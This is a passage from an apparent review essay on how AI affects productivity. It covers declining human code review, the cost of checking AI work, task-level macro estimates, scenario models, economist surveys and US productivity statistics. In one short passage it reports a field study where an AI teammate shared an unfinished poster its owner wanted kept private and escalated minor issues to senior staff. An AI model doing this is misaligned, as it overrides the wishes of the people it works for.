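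The volume of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by letting AI review code. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewed 84% by the end. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which suggests that quality did not collapse. But this measure covers only problems that someone notices quickly, so it would miss code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

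Human review has also declined elsewhere, though less uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few very active users probably account for it. Among contributors the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

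### Why the estimates differ

The estimated effect of AI on pull requests is 23% in Chen and Stratton's firms, about 50% at the company that He and colleagues studied, and 150% among GitHub users with all three generations of tools. Much of this gap arises because the studies define adopters differently. Chen and Stratton count everyone at a firm that adopts a tool, including engineers who hardly use it, while the other two studies follow people who use AI. At the company with the doubling target, the heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, so an average over a whole firm will be far below the gain of its heaviest users.

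The settings differ too. A developer on GitHub can start a small public project and release it without asking anyone, while code written in a firm often has to fit into an old system. The gain that He and colleagues found was 44% in repositories begun since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

Only two of the studies measured anything close to finished output, and both found that most of the gain disappeared before that point. Their figures of 30% more releases and at most 12% more completed tasks do not conflict, because they describe different products in different settings. The company that doubled its pull requests does not contradict these findings either, since a merged pull request is still an intermediate step. Its experience does suggest that review slows a firm only as long as the firm requires humans to do it. It is still unclear what a firm loses by dropping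 human review.

The comparison between assistants and agents is the most useful one for the forecast, since agents can do more. Agents brought clearly larger gains in code than assistants did, in both Chen and Stratton's data and the GitHub data. They also brought more releases among GitHub users, but in firms neither kind of tool produced a measurable rise in completed work. Because agents differ from assistants in design as well as in their underlying models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model.

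Evidence on better models within the same kind of tool is thinner. Demirer and colleagues report that the effects on GitHub users tracked the timing of major model launches. In a test of three releases of Anthropic's Claude, however, He and colleagues found that AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any of them. This fits Hua's finding that losing access to Fable 5 barely changed how much work developers merged, but the test was weak because only 36 developers still worked without AI after the last release and the company's logs did not record which model anyone used.

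### Linked tasks and the cost of checking

If someone has to check every piece of AI work, the saving depends largely on how many checks a job needs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A firm can give AI several consecutive steps as one chain and have a person check only the final result. For example, a data scientist might ask a model to find the data, analyse them and draft a report, then check only the report.

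Suppose a job has three steps that each take 20 minutes by hand, and checking takes 10 minutes whether AI did one step or all three. If the result is wrong, the AI tries again and someone checks again. When the AI gets each step right 40% of the time, the fastest option is to do everything by hand, which takes an hour. That is also the fastest option at 20%, so doubling the success rate from 20% to 40% saves no time. At 70%, the fastest option is to have the AI do all three steps and check the result after each attempt, which takes an average of 29 minutes. At 90%, this takes an average of 14 minutes.

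In this model, better AI can bring no benefit for a long time and then a large one, but only if the firm reorganises the job when AI reaches the threshold. The order of the steps also matters. If a step that only a person can do sits between two that AI can do, the firm needs two checks instead of one. In data on AI use, the researchers found that the steps people give to AI tend to be next to each other, and that AI does a smaller share of the work in jobs where the suitable steps are scattered. This supports the idea of chains, but it does not show that productivity jumps at a threshold.

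Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that more computing power quickly lowers the cost of having AI do a task, but the cost of checking the result falls slowly because it depends on human time and experience. As models improve, the work they can do outgrows what people can afford to check, which limits the benefit. Firms then have an incentive to use unchecked work, because they keep the savings while others bear part of the risk. Using AI to check the work may create false confidence if it has the same blind spots as the AI that did the work.

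In the chaining model, one check can cover more and more work, whereas Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become the scarce resource. Which view is closer to the truth depends on whether someone can judge a long piece of work by its result. It is easy to check that a program runs faster and still gives the same answers, but hard to judge whether a large new system will still be easy to modify in three years. The ceiling on quality in Merali's experiment suggests that even short business tasks can be hard to judge.

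### Better coordination or better organisation

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, argue that tests of single models miss the ability that matters most for firms. The three economists and AI researchers at Google DeepMind distinguish competence, or skill at tasks, from coordination, the ability to work productively with others. In their main example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

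L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

where L is the team's competence and c its average coordination. Doubling competence doubles output per worker in a firm of any size but does not change which size works best. That size is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, which gives 6 workers when c is 0.75, about 16 when it is 0.9 and 174 when it is 0.99. Above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so there is no best size.

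Competence depends on the team. Imas and colleagues combine skill scores with a harmonic mean because a weak skill holds back the whole product. By this measure, a coder who scored 9 at coding and 1 at writing would have a competence of only 1.8, as would a writer with the reverse scores. Together they would average 5 on each skill, so their joint competence would be 5. An AI that scored 3 on both skills would score higher than either person alone but lower than the pair. A model can therefore outscore most individuals on a benchmark and still add little to a firm whose people already cover for each other's weaknesses.

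On this account, more competent models will lower costs and change which workers a firm needs, but the largest change will come when AI agents coordinate well enough to pass the threshold of 1. One giant firm staffed by AI could then outcompete the rest in a large enough market. Imas and colleagues say their scenarios are not forecasts, and whether AI will cross the threshold is an open empirical question. They cite 2025 tests in which teams of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, and others in which adding agents made sequential planning 39% to 70% worse. They also cite a September 2026 interview in which OpenAI's Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

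The argument overlooks human review, which the software studies found to be the bottleneck, because the model has no separate cost for checking work. Agents that work together perfectly could still produce more code than people can review. Coordination would remove that limit only if the firm trusted the agents to approve their own work.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, thinks the way companies are organised limits their gains. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports that executives at firms that had adopted AI aggressively told him a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive within a year, but their companies had not. The teams' work ran into legal, marketing and sales departments that still operated as before, and caused infighting. Mollick argues that current AI is built for one person at a time, so a company that gives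 10,000 employees a powerful model has 10,000 private accounts and no advantage as an organisation.

These are executives' impressions, and nobody appears to have measured the hundredfold gains. The uneven pattern is still plausible, because heavy users gained much more than others at the company with the doubling target. Mollick also blames some of the trouble on the models. Google researchers placed an AI teammate in more than 20 teams for five months. It did a lot of useful work, but it also took minor problems to senior staff and shared an unfinished poster its owner had wanted to keep private. A model with better social judgement would presumably do less of this, so the two accounts overlap.

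These explanations lead to different expectations for more capable models. If Mollick is right, better models will mostly widen the gap between a few small teams and everyone else, and pass-through will rise in companies that redesign their work. Some evidence already supports this. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* cites an experiment in which Kim and colleagues (2026) gave startups the same AI tools and training but taught only some founders how to reorganise production around them. The paper reports that the experiment fits the older finding that information technology benefits firms mainly when they also change their organisation. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that American manufacturers that adopted industrial AI lost productivity at first and gained later, with the losses concentrated in older businesses. Their data are from 2017 and 2021 and concern specialised systems,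 but the delay resembles the one that followed the adoption of electric motors.

If Imas and colleagues are right, progress in coordination among agents could matter more than anything existing companies do to reorganise. Researchers could measure that progress by testing whether each agent produces more as its team grows. They would also need to study new firms, because the largest gains might come from those that replace existing companies rather than from existing companies that adopt AI. A study of pass-through in established firms alone could keep finding small effects even as those firms lost customers to new ones.

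## Estimating the effect on the whole economy

The studies of pass-through mainly cover one industry, so economists usually estimate the effect on a whole country by adding up the savings on individual tasks. Published estimates range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a GDP almost a third larger by 2030. Most of the difference comes from a few inputs that readers can examine separately.

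### Adding up the savings on tasks

The usual starting point is Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When an activity becomes slightly cheaper to perform, total factor productivity rises by roughly the cost saving multiplied by the activity's share of spending:

productivity gain ≈ share of spending affected × average cost saving

If a country spends 5% of its GDP on bookkeeping and AI makes bookkeeping 20% cheaper, productivity rises by about 1% (0.05 × 0.20), because the people and equipment no longer needed can produce something else. This calculation uses Hulten's theorem, which assumes that markets work well enough to move them to other uses. The theorem is an approximation for small changes, so the estimate can be far off if the changes are as large as some people expect from AI.

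The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first released in 2024. Later in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got a result ten times as large. Both estimates multiply four inputs, which the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists side by side. For each input, the last column below shows what Acemoglu's estimate would become if he replaced only that input with Aghion and Bunel's.

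| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's result with this input replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

The share of exposed tasks triples the result on its own, the share worth automating more than doubles it, and the cost saving raises it by half. Trials of AI on single tasks measure only the cost saving, so even much better trials would leave most of this disagreement unresolved.

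Exposure is hard to measure because it is a judgement about what AI could do. Acemoglu's figure comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who had people rate whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, alone or with software built around it. The answer depends heavily on whether one counts software that nobody has written yet. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aghion and Bunel used ratings that count such software, but those ratings were for GPT-4, a model from 2023.

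More capable models could raise any of the first three inputs by speeding up tasks that earlier models could not, making more tasks worth automating, or saving more on each task. An estimate that holds all three constant measures the benefit of AI at one level of capability, so it can't confirm or refute a forecast of how the benefit changes as capability grows.

### Merali's estimate of 20%

Merali tried to build better models into the formula. The calculation starts from the 81% rise in earnings per minute in the experiment with office tasks, and assumes that better models will cut the time per task by a further 8% a year. After five years a task would take 66% as long as it does with current AI (0.92 to the fifth power). A worker would then produce 1.813 / 0.659 = 2.75 times as much per hour as someone without AI, or 175% more. Merali used this midpoint to represent the whole decade and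 multiplied it by Acemoglu's exposure and a labour share of 57%:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 19.9%

Someone who produces 175% more per hour, or 2.75 times as much, needs 36% of the original time for each piece of work, a saving of 64%. Acemoglu describes the formula's input as "average task-level cost savings", so the input here is 64% rather than 175%, and the formula gives 7.2%.

The distinction between extra output per hour and time saved hardly matters for small gains. A worker who produces 27% more per hour saves 21% of the time, so confusing the two would have changed Acemoglu's result only slightly. For a gain of 175%, using output per hour instead of time saved nearly triples the result. It also removes the upper limit. Nobody can save more than 100% of a cost, so the formula based on savings can't give more than 11.3% for these tasks (0.199 × 0.57), however good the models become. With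 Merali's version, the projected 317% rise in output per hour by the tenth year would give a gain of 36%.

Merali also left out the share of exposed tasks worth automating, assuming that running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages. That may be true of many office tasks, but firms also pay people to check AI's work and reorganise their own work. Using Acemoglu's estimate of this share, 23%, would reduce the corrected figure from 7.2% to 1.7%, and using Aghion and Bunel's estimate, 50%, would reduce it to 3.6%.

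The starting point is doubtful too, since people with AI in the experiment finished only 6% sooner on average. If it starts from 6%, the same projection gives a 38% time saving after five years and a 4.3% gain for the whole economy, before allowing for tasks that are not worth automating.

Merali's estimate assumes that the share of exposed tasks stays at 19.9% for a decade. This makes the estimate too low, because ten years of progress should let AI speed up many tasks it can't speed up now. With Aghion and Bunel's share of 60%, the corrected formula gives a gain of 22% if every exposed task is worth automating and 11% if half are. A gain of about 20% is therefore possible, but most of it would come from AI speeding up more tasks, which the experiment did not measure.

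### How slow tasks limit the gain

Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable for large gains because the shares of spending change. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, a smaller share of spending goes to the tasks that AI makes cheaper.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, assume an elasticity of 0.5. In a simple economy where labour is the only input and workers can move freely between tasks, that value gives an exact formula. If AI lets people do a share s of all tasks k times faster, output per worker is multiplied by

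[(1 − s) + s/√k]^−2

For example, suppose AI makes a fifth of tasks four times faster. The square root of 4 is 2, so the term in brackets is 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9. One divided by 0.9 squared is 1.23, so output per worker rises by 23%.

| Share of tasks AI speeds up | Twice as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 34% | 49% | 56% |
| 40% | 28% | 89% | 144% | 178% |
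| 60% | 47% | 188% | 373% | 525% |

If AI did a fifth of all work instantly and for free, output per worker would rise by no more than 56%. Part of that gain would come from workers moving to the remaining tasks. The rest would come from doing more of the automated tasks in place of others. For example, a firm might run many more analyses so that its managers need fewer meetings.

Each further speedup adds less to output because the faster tasks become a smaller share of the economy. Once AI has made a fifth of tasks ten times faster, those tasks account for only about 7% of spending. Doubling their speed again raises output by 4%, compared with 13% for the first doubling.

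Once AI has made some tasks much faster, extending it to new tasks adds much more than speeding up the same tasks further. If a fifth of tasks are done ten times as fast, the overall gain is 34%. Unlimited further speed on those tasks would add 22 percentage points, while the same tenfold speed on another fifth of tasks would add 55. The difference is smaller early on. If a fifth of tasks are done twice as fast, the gain is 13%. Doubling the speed again raises it to 23%, and doubling the number of tasks instead raises it to 28%.

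In the long run, what the UK government's forecast calls scope matters more than what it calls impact, so a model that does one more kind of work adequately can be worth more to the economy than one that does existing kinds very well. Benchmarks that measure progress only on work AI already does well will tend to overstate the economic value of that progress.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity, and the evidence for any particular value is thin. Korinek and colleagues trace 0.5 to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates range from below one to above one. Jones and Tonetti (2026) used evidence on how easily capital replaces labour to bound the elasticity between tasks, and assumed a value below 0.5. At such low values, the slowest tasks limit output, so speeding up the others adds little. Demirer and colleagues estimated a value of 0.25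 for code and human review. At that value, speeding up a fifth of tasks could add at most 35% to output, compared with 56% at 0.5.

Whether Merali's figure is right also depends on the elasticity. If labour on exposed tasks makes up 11.3% of all costs and becomes 2.75 times as productive, output rises by 9.7% with an elasticity of 0.5, 12% with an elasticity of one, and 19.9% with an elasticity of two. Merali's arithmetic is therefore correct for an economy in which the tasks that AI speeds up can readily replace the others. The studies of software firms suggest that such replacement is difficult, at least for writing and reviewing code.

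### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude. They divide the American workforce into people in cognitive jobs, such as managers, programmers and office staff, and everyone else. In their model, AI affects only the cognitive jobs, where it either helps a worker do a task or does the task itself, and workers who lose their jobs need time to find new ones.

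| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI when doing those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
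| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Total factor productivity | 0.7% higher | 3.1% higher | 13.4% higher |
| Average wage | 0.7% higher | 2.1% higher | 9.7% higher |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | 0.4% higher | 0.3% lower | 11.5% lower |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The productivity results are close to those given by Hulten's theorem. In the substantial scenario, people use AI for 12% of all the work they do (0.30 × 0.40). Labour earns 60% of income, and the 57% productivity gain is 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, so the theorem's simple formula gives a rise in productivity of about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 3.2%. The full model gives a slightly lower figure. In the extreme scenario, it gives 13.4%, compared with 14.4% from the formula.

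GDP rises more than twice as much as productivity because automation requires investment in computers and data centres. The capital stock in 2030 is 14% larger than without AI in the substantial scenario and 56% larger in the extreme one. People have to pay for that investment, so the rise in GDP overstates how much better off they are. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors can supply the extra capital fairly readily, partly because companies can build data centres in a year or two.

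The scenarios raise capability and adoption together, but the formula can be used to roughly separate their effects. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks and raises productivity on them by 123%. If AI were that capable but people used it for only 20% of that work, as in the modest scenario, productivity across the economy would rise by about 4.8%, a third of the extreme gain. With the modest scenario's capability and the extreme scenario's adoption, it would rise by 2.2%. Most of the extreme gain therefore comes from combining greater capability with wider adoption, which supports the Government Office for Science's more recent view that capability alone does not determine the outcome.

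Adoption is still at an early stage. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affects 14% of tasks and that people use it for 10% of the work in those tasks, or 1.4% of all work. They call the 14% figure conservative. It is based on records of how people use Claude, with half weight given to work in which AI only assists. If AI raises productivity by 35% each time people use it, the formula gives a total benefit of about 0.25% so far, too small to see in most national statistics.

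Their figures for the gain per task come from field trials and leading firms. An estimate based on conversations with Claude was much higher, at about five times the output per hour, but they did not use it even in the extreme scenario. They were probably right to leave it out, because people tend to bring a chatbot the tasks that suit AI best, and the conversations don't show how long people spend checking the work afterwards.

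The OECD's 2026 report *Foundations for Growth and Competitiveness* gives a similarly wide range, according to the Conversable Economist blog. It estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade if firms adopt it slowly. In the most optimistic scenario, AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did and gains new capabilities, adding up to 1.3 points a year. Over ten years, output per hour would rise by an extra 2–4% in the slow case and up to 14% in the most optimistic one. Because the optimistic scenario changes both adoption and capability, it does not show how much better models would add by themselves.

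A larger economy does not necessarily make most people richer. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is only 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, while capital owners' income is 81% higher. Wages rise by a third in jobs that AI does not affect, because those workers become scarce, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The gain is large enough that taxes and transfers could leave everyone better off, but the model does not assume that governments will redistribute it.

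Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and leave out several forces that could greatly change the results. In their model, robots do not improve, which keeps physical work slow. Unemployed people also do not cut their spending enough to cause a recession, so the model can't produce an outcome like the Government Office for Science's Transformation Economy, where growth falls because AI has replaced so many workers.

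AI's effect on research is small because the model assumes that research gets the same share of GDP with AI as without it. AI therefore helps research mainly by making the whole economy larger. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise have been. Korinek and colleagues consider this a lower bound because they do not model the possibility that AI speeds up AI research.

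### If AI could do all necessary work

The ceiling in the bottleneck formula rises steeply as AI can speed up more tasks. If AI could speed up half of all tasks without limit, output per worker would rise at most fourfold. At 90% of tasks, the limit would be a hundredfold. Bottlenecks can therefore hold growth back for a long time, but they would no longer do so if AI could speed up every task, because the formula then reduces to k and output grows exactly in proportion to speed.

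In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo studies an economy that has reached this point. He assumes that computers with enough computing power can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines and work that depends on human contact. He also assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit.

In this analysis, a task is a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, unless its value also grows without limit. Producing energy and feeding people are possible examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow even if the amount of that work stays fixed. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

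Restrepo shows that computers eventually do at least some of the work in every bottleneck task. If people alone did one of these tasks, its output would stay limited by the number of people while everything else expanded. Its value would rise until using computers for it became worthwhile, even if they were very inefficient at it. Supplementary work can remain entirely human because its value never rises that far.

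Computing power and human work then simply add up. If all work is a bottleneck, total output is

A × (Q + H)

where Q is the available computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from each unit. Suppose Q and H are both 100. People then earn half of all income. If computing power grows tenfold, the total rises from 200 to 1,100, so output is 5.5 times as large, but people still contribute 100 and their share falls to 9%. After another tenfold increase it is 1%. Wages do not fall along the way, and Restrepo finds that on average they are higher than before AI could do all work. They just stop rising with the economy.

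The theory describes where an economy ends up, but not how quickly it gets there. Its assumption about physical work is especially demanding, because that work requires machines and energy as well as computing power. Still, weak links limit growth only as long as AI can't do the work in them at a reasonable cost, so evidence of bottlenecks in today's firms can't settle what much more capable AI would do.

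### What economists expect from more capable AI

Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast the American economy under different levels of AI capability, which bears more directly on the UK government's claim than a single forecast does. They ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. After screening, the sample included 69 economists, 52 people who worked in AI companies or on AI policy, and 38 forecasters with outstanding records of accuracy. They also surveyed 401 members of the public.

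Each participant considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. With slow progress, it can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a human, and participants had to judge how quickly people would adopt it. On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

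| Economists' median forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Yearly labour productivity growth by 2030 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Yearly labour productivity growth by 2050 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8% | 13% | 24% |
| Workers' share of output, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income, 2050 | $91,900 | $95,100 | $100,000 |
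| Life satisfaction out of 10, 2050 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The economists expect more capable AI to bring more growth, partly because people will use it for more of their work. By 2050, they expect productivity growth to be twice as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. But they expect the typical household's income to be only 9% higher, and life satisfaction to be slightly lower.

Their forecasts are more cautious than the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. Growth of 3.3% a year instead of 2.0% would make the economy about 6.5% larger after five years, compared with 32% in the institute's scenario, even though the survey's rapid scenario includes capable robots and the institute's does not. Part of the difference is timing, because AI need not reach the rapid scenario's level until the end of 2030, after the period the growth forecasts cover. But even for the late 2040s,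 the economists' median forecast with rapid progress is only 3.5% a year, while people who work in AI expect 5.3%.

The economists most often attributed their caution to slow adoption. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade conflicts. These reasons are plausible, but the survey website prominently displayed historical growth rates, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have kept forecasts close to those rates.

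The sample also has weaknesses. Only a small fraction of the invited experts took part, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and region, which made little difference, but they could not adjust for the possibility that economists unusually interested in AI were more likely to spend about eight hours on the survey.

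The participants also answered before most of the progress of 2026. A survey in February found that people had begun to think rapid progress more likely, though their economic forecasts had hardly changed. By then, on METR's measure, the best models could already complete programming tasks that take people about 12 hours half the time, which is close to what the slow scenario describes for 2030. The 39% chance given to slow progress may therefore already be out of date, but the forecasts for each scenario do not depend on how likely that scenario is.

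Economists who disagree about AI's effect may expect different capabilities, or different results from the same capabilities. Karger and colleagues measured how much each kind of disagreement contributed to the variance, or spread, of forecasts. For GDP growth to 2030, disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario for AI progress made up 16% of the variance, compared with 0.3% for disagreement about which scenario would occur. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Finding out whether rapid progress had happened would remove only about 5% of the variance.

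This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that the dispute was mainly about AI, not economics. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may arise because people picture different things under the same label. In the rapid scenario, for example, one person might imagine superb AI programmers but clumsy robots, while another might imagine both working well. Karger and colleagues looked for this in the written explanations and concluded that it had only a limited effect.

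A survey of the public by Korinek and colleagues implies a more optimistic forecast for the near future. In August 2026, they asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. With the median answers as inputs, the institute's model predicts that AI will raise GDP in 2030 by about 8%. But about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to at least halve the time.

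## Reading the national statistics and what they leave out

The figures of Korinek and colleagues imply a gain of about 0.25% for the United States so far, which would hardly show in national statistics. But productivity has grown unusually fast in recent years, and some economists think AI is the reason. Checking this requires subtracting the growth that has other causes.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so recent growth is fast only compared with the slow period before it.

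News reports often use a more dramatic figure. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) led with productivity growth of 4.9%, which is the change in the third quarter alone expressed as an annual rate. Output per hour rose about 1.2% during that quarter.

Revisions can also be larger than the effect a reader is looking for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate of productivity growth, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 percentage points lower than its current one. Earlier in 2026, the bureau had lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised measured productivity even though its estimate of output had not changed.

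### How much of the growth comes from technology

Economists divide growth in labour productivity into four contributions:

growth in output per hour = total factor productivity + capital per hour + workers' skills + utilisation

Utilisation is how intensively firms use the people and equipment they already have. If a waiter serves twelve tables instead of eight because the restaurant has filled up, output per hour rises by half without any new technology. Capital's contribution to growth in output per hour is the growth in equipment per hour worked, multiplied by capital's share of income. If equipment per hour grows by 3% and capital earns 40% of income, capital contributes 1.2 percentage points.

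Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, divided growth in output per hour into its sources for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Output per hour grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, one percentage point faster than between 2005 and 2022. Capital and utilisation together contributed 1.3 points, nearly double their earlier contribution. Total factor productivity contributed 0.7 points, up from 0.5, so it explains only about a fifth of the acceleration. Total factor productivity grew by 2% a year during the computer boom of 1996–2004.

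Slow growth in total factor productivity suggests that most of the extra output came from buying more equipment and using existing resources more intensively. AI could still be useful, because much of its benefit may come through computers and data centres, which the national accounts treat as capital.

The most recent figures are weaker still. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* shows growth of 1.1% in the year to mid-2026, but a fall of 0.4% after adjusting for utilisation. Technology is unlikely to have got worse, though, and the adjustment relies on an estimate of effort, which nobody can observe directly. The adjusted series also swung from an annual rate of +2.4% in the third quarter of 2025 to −2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, so Li's average over more than three years is better evidence.

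CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers another explanation based on the business cycle. Philip Luck, an economist at the Washington think tank, argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since been shedding the excess. Output has grown at about the same pace as in 2013–2019, but annual growth in labour input has been 1.3 percentage points lower. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3% a year to about 5%.

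Luck found that the industries that had kept the most surplus labour later showed the sharpest slowdown in hours worked. None of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries those would be. This is good evidence about how the acceleration began, but the detailed industry productivity data end in 2024, before coding agents became common. Firms can shed surplus workers only once, yet output per hour was still growing quickly in late 2026.

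Luck reports that capital grew more slowly than before, while Li finds that capital and utilisation contributed more. Both can be right because output per hour depends on capital per hour. If hours worked stop growing, capital per hour can rise even while the total capital stock grows more slowly.

### Separating spending on AI from the use of AI

A data centre adds to measured investment even if nobody benefits from the AI that runs in it. In *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, Lichtenberg (2025) reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman removed investment in data centres and information technology from American growth in early 2025 and found almost no growth left. That calculation doesn't show what would have happened without the boom, because it leaves out where the equipment came from and what people would have bought instead.

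Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how much the AI boom had raised GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that the United States imported 75% of the extra investment, and imports do not add to GDP. The boom also raised interest rates, which discouraged investment elsewhere. As a result, the construction boom had raised GDP by only 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying rise in share prices.

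Furman acknowledges in *What If?* that the model tends to show small responses to any change, so the true effect could be larger. Even so, extra demand from the AI boom probably explains little of the rise in productivity growth. A 0.6% increase in GDP over two years is small compared with a rise of one percentage point in annual productivity growth, and some of the GDP increase came from more people having jobs.

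Furman's estimates exclude any gain from using AI. Furman believes such a gain has begun to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### The case that the gain is already visible

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, was more confident in early 2026. He believes the United States is entering a "harvest phase" in which earlier investment in AI pays off, according to *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026). He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its ten-year average. He based this on a downward revision of 403,000 jobs and a figure of 3.7% for fourth-quarter GDP growth, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, which also notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm.

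If fewer people produced more, productivity must have risen, but the official figure was lower than Brynjolfsson expected. CME Group reports that productivity grew 2.2% in 2025, the year Brynjolfsson used as evidence, down from 3.0% in 2024. A later official release, reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, lowered the 2025 figure to 2.1% and put fourth-quarter output growth at 1.5%.

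Gaps between output growth and job growth are common. According to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, the gap has been at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950.

The timing is also a problem for this account. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, written for the Economic Innovation Group, dates the faster growth to mid-2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT. Americans had begun to change jobs and start businesses more often as the pandemic receded, which may have raised productivity. The Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also conclude that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI and that AI's effect so far appears small, though they expect large and lasting effects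 later.

AI could still have sustained an acceleration that something else started. To check, Syverson compared the share of firms using AI in each industry with the change in that industry's contribution to productivity growth. Industries that used more AI tended to improve more, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Without retail, where productivity accelerated although few firms used AI, the correlation was more than twice as strong. Syverson warns against relying on this result, since dropping an inconvenient industry makes it easy to find a pattern. In a similar comparison, Li found that professional services contributed more to growth than before, while information, finance and education, which also use AI heavily, did not.

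Comparing industries helps control for causes that affect the whole economy, but there are so few industries that only a large effect would be detectable. The results are therefore consistent with either a modest gain from AI or none.

Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. Firms in most rich countries can buy the same frontier models, so if capability alone determined the benefit, productivity should have accelerated in all of them. Capital Economics found that productivity was growing much faster in the United States than in other developed economies in late 2025, and took this as a sign of lasting benefits from AI. American firms may be using the models better, but the difference could equally come from something specific to the United States, such as firms shedding surplus workers.

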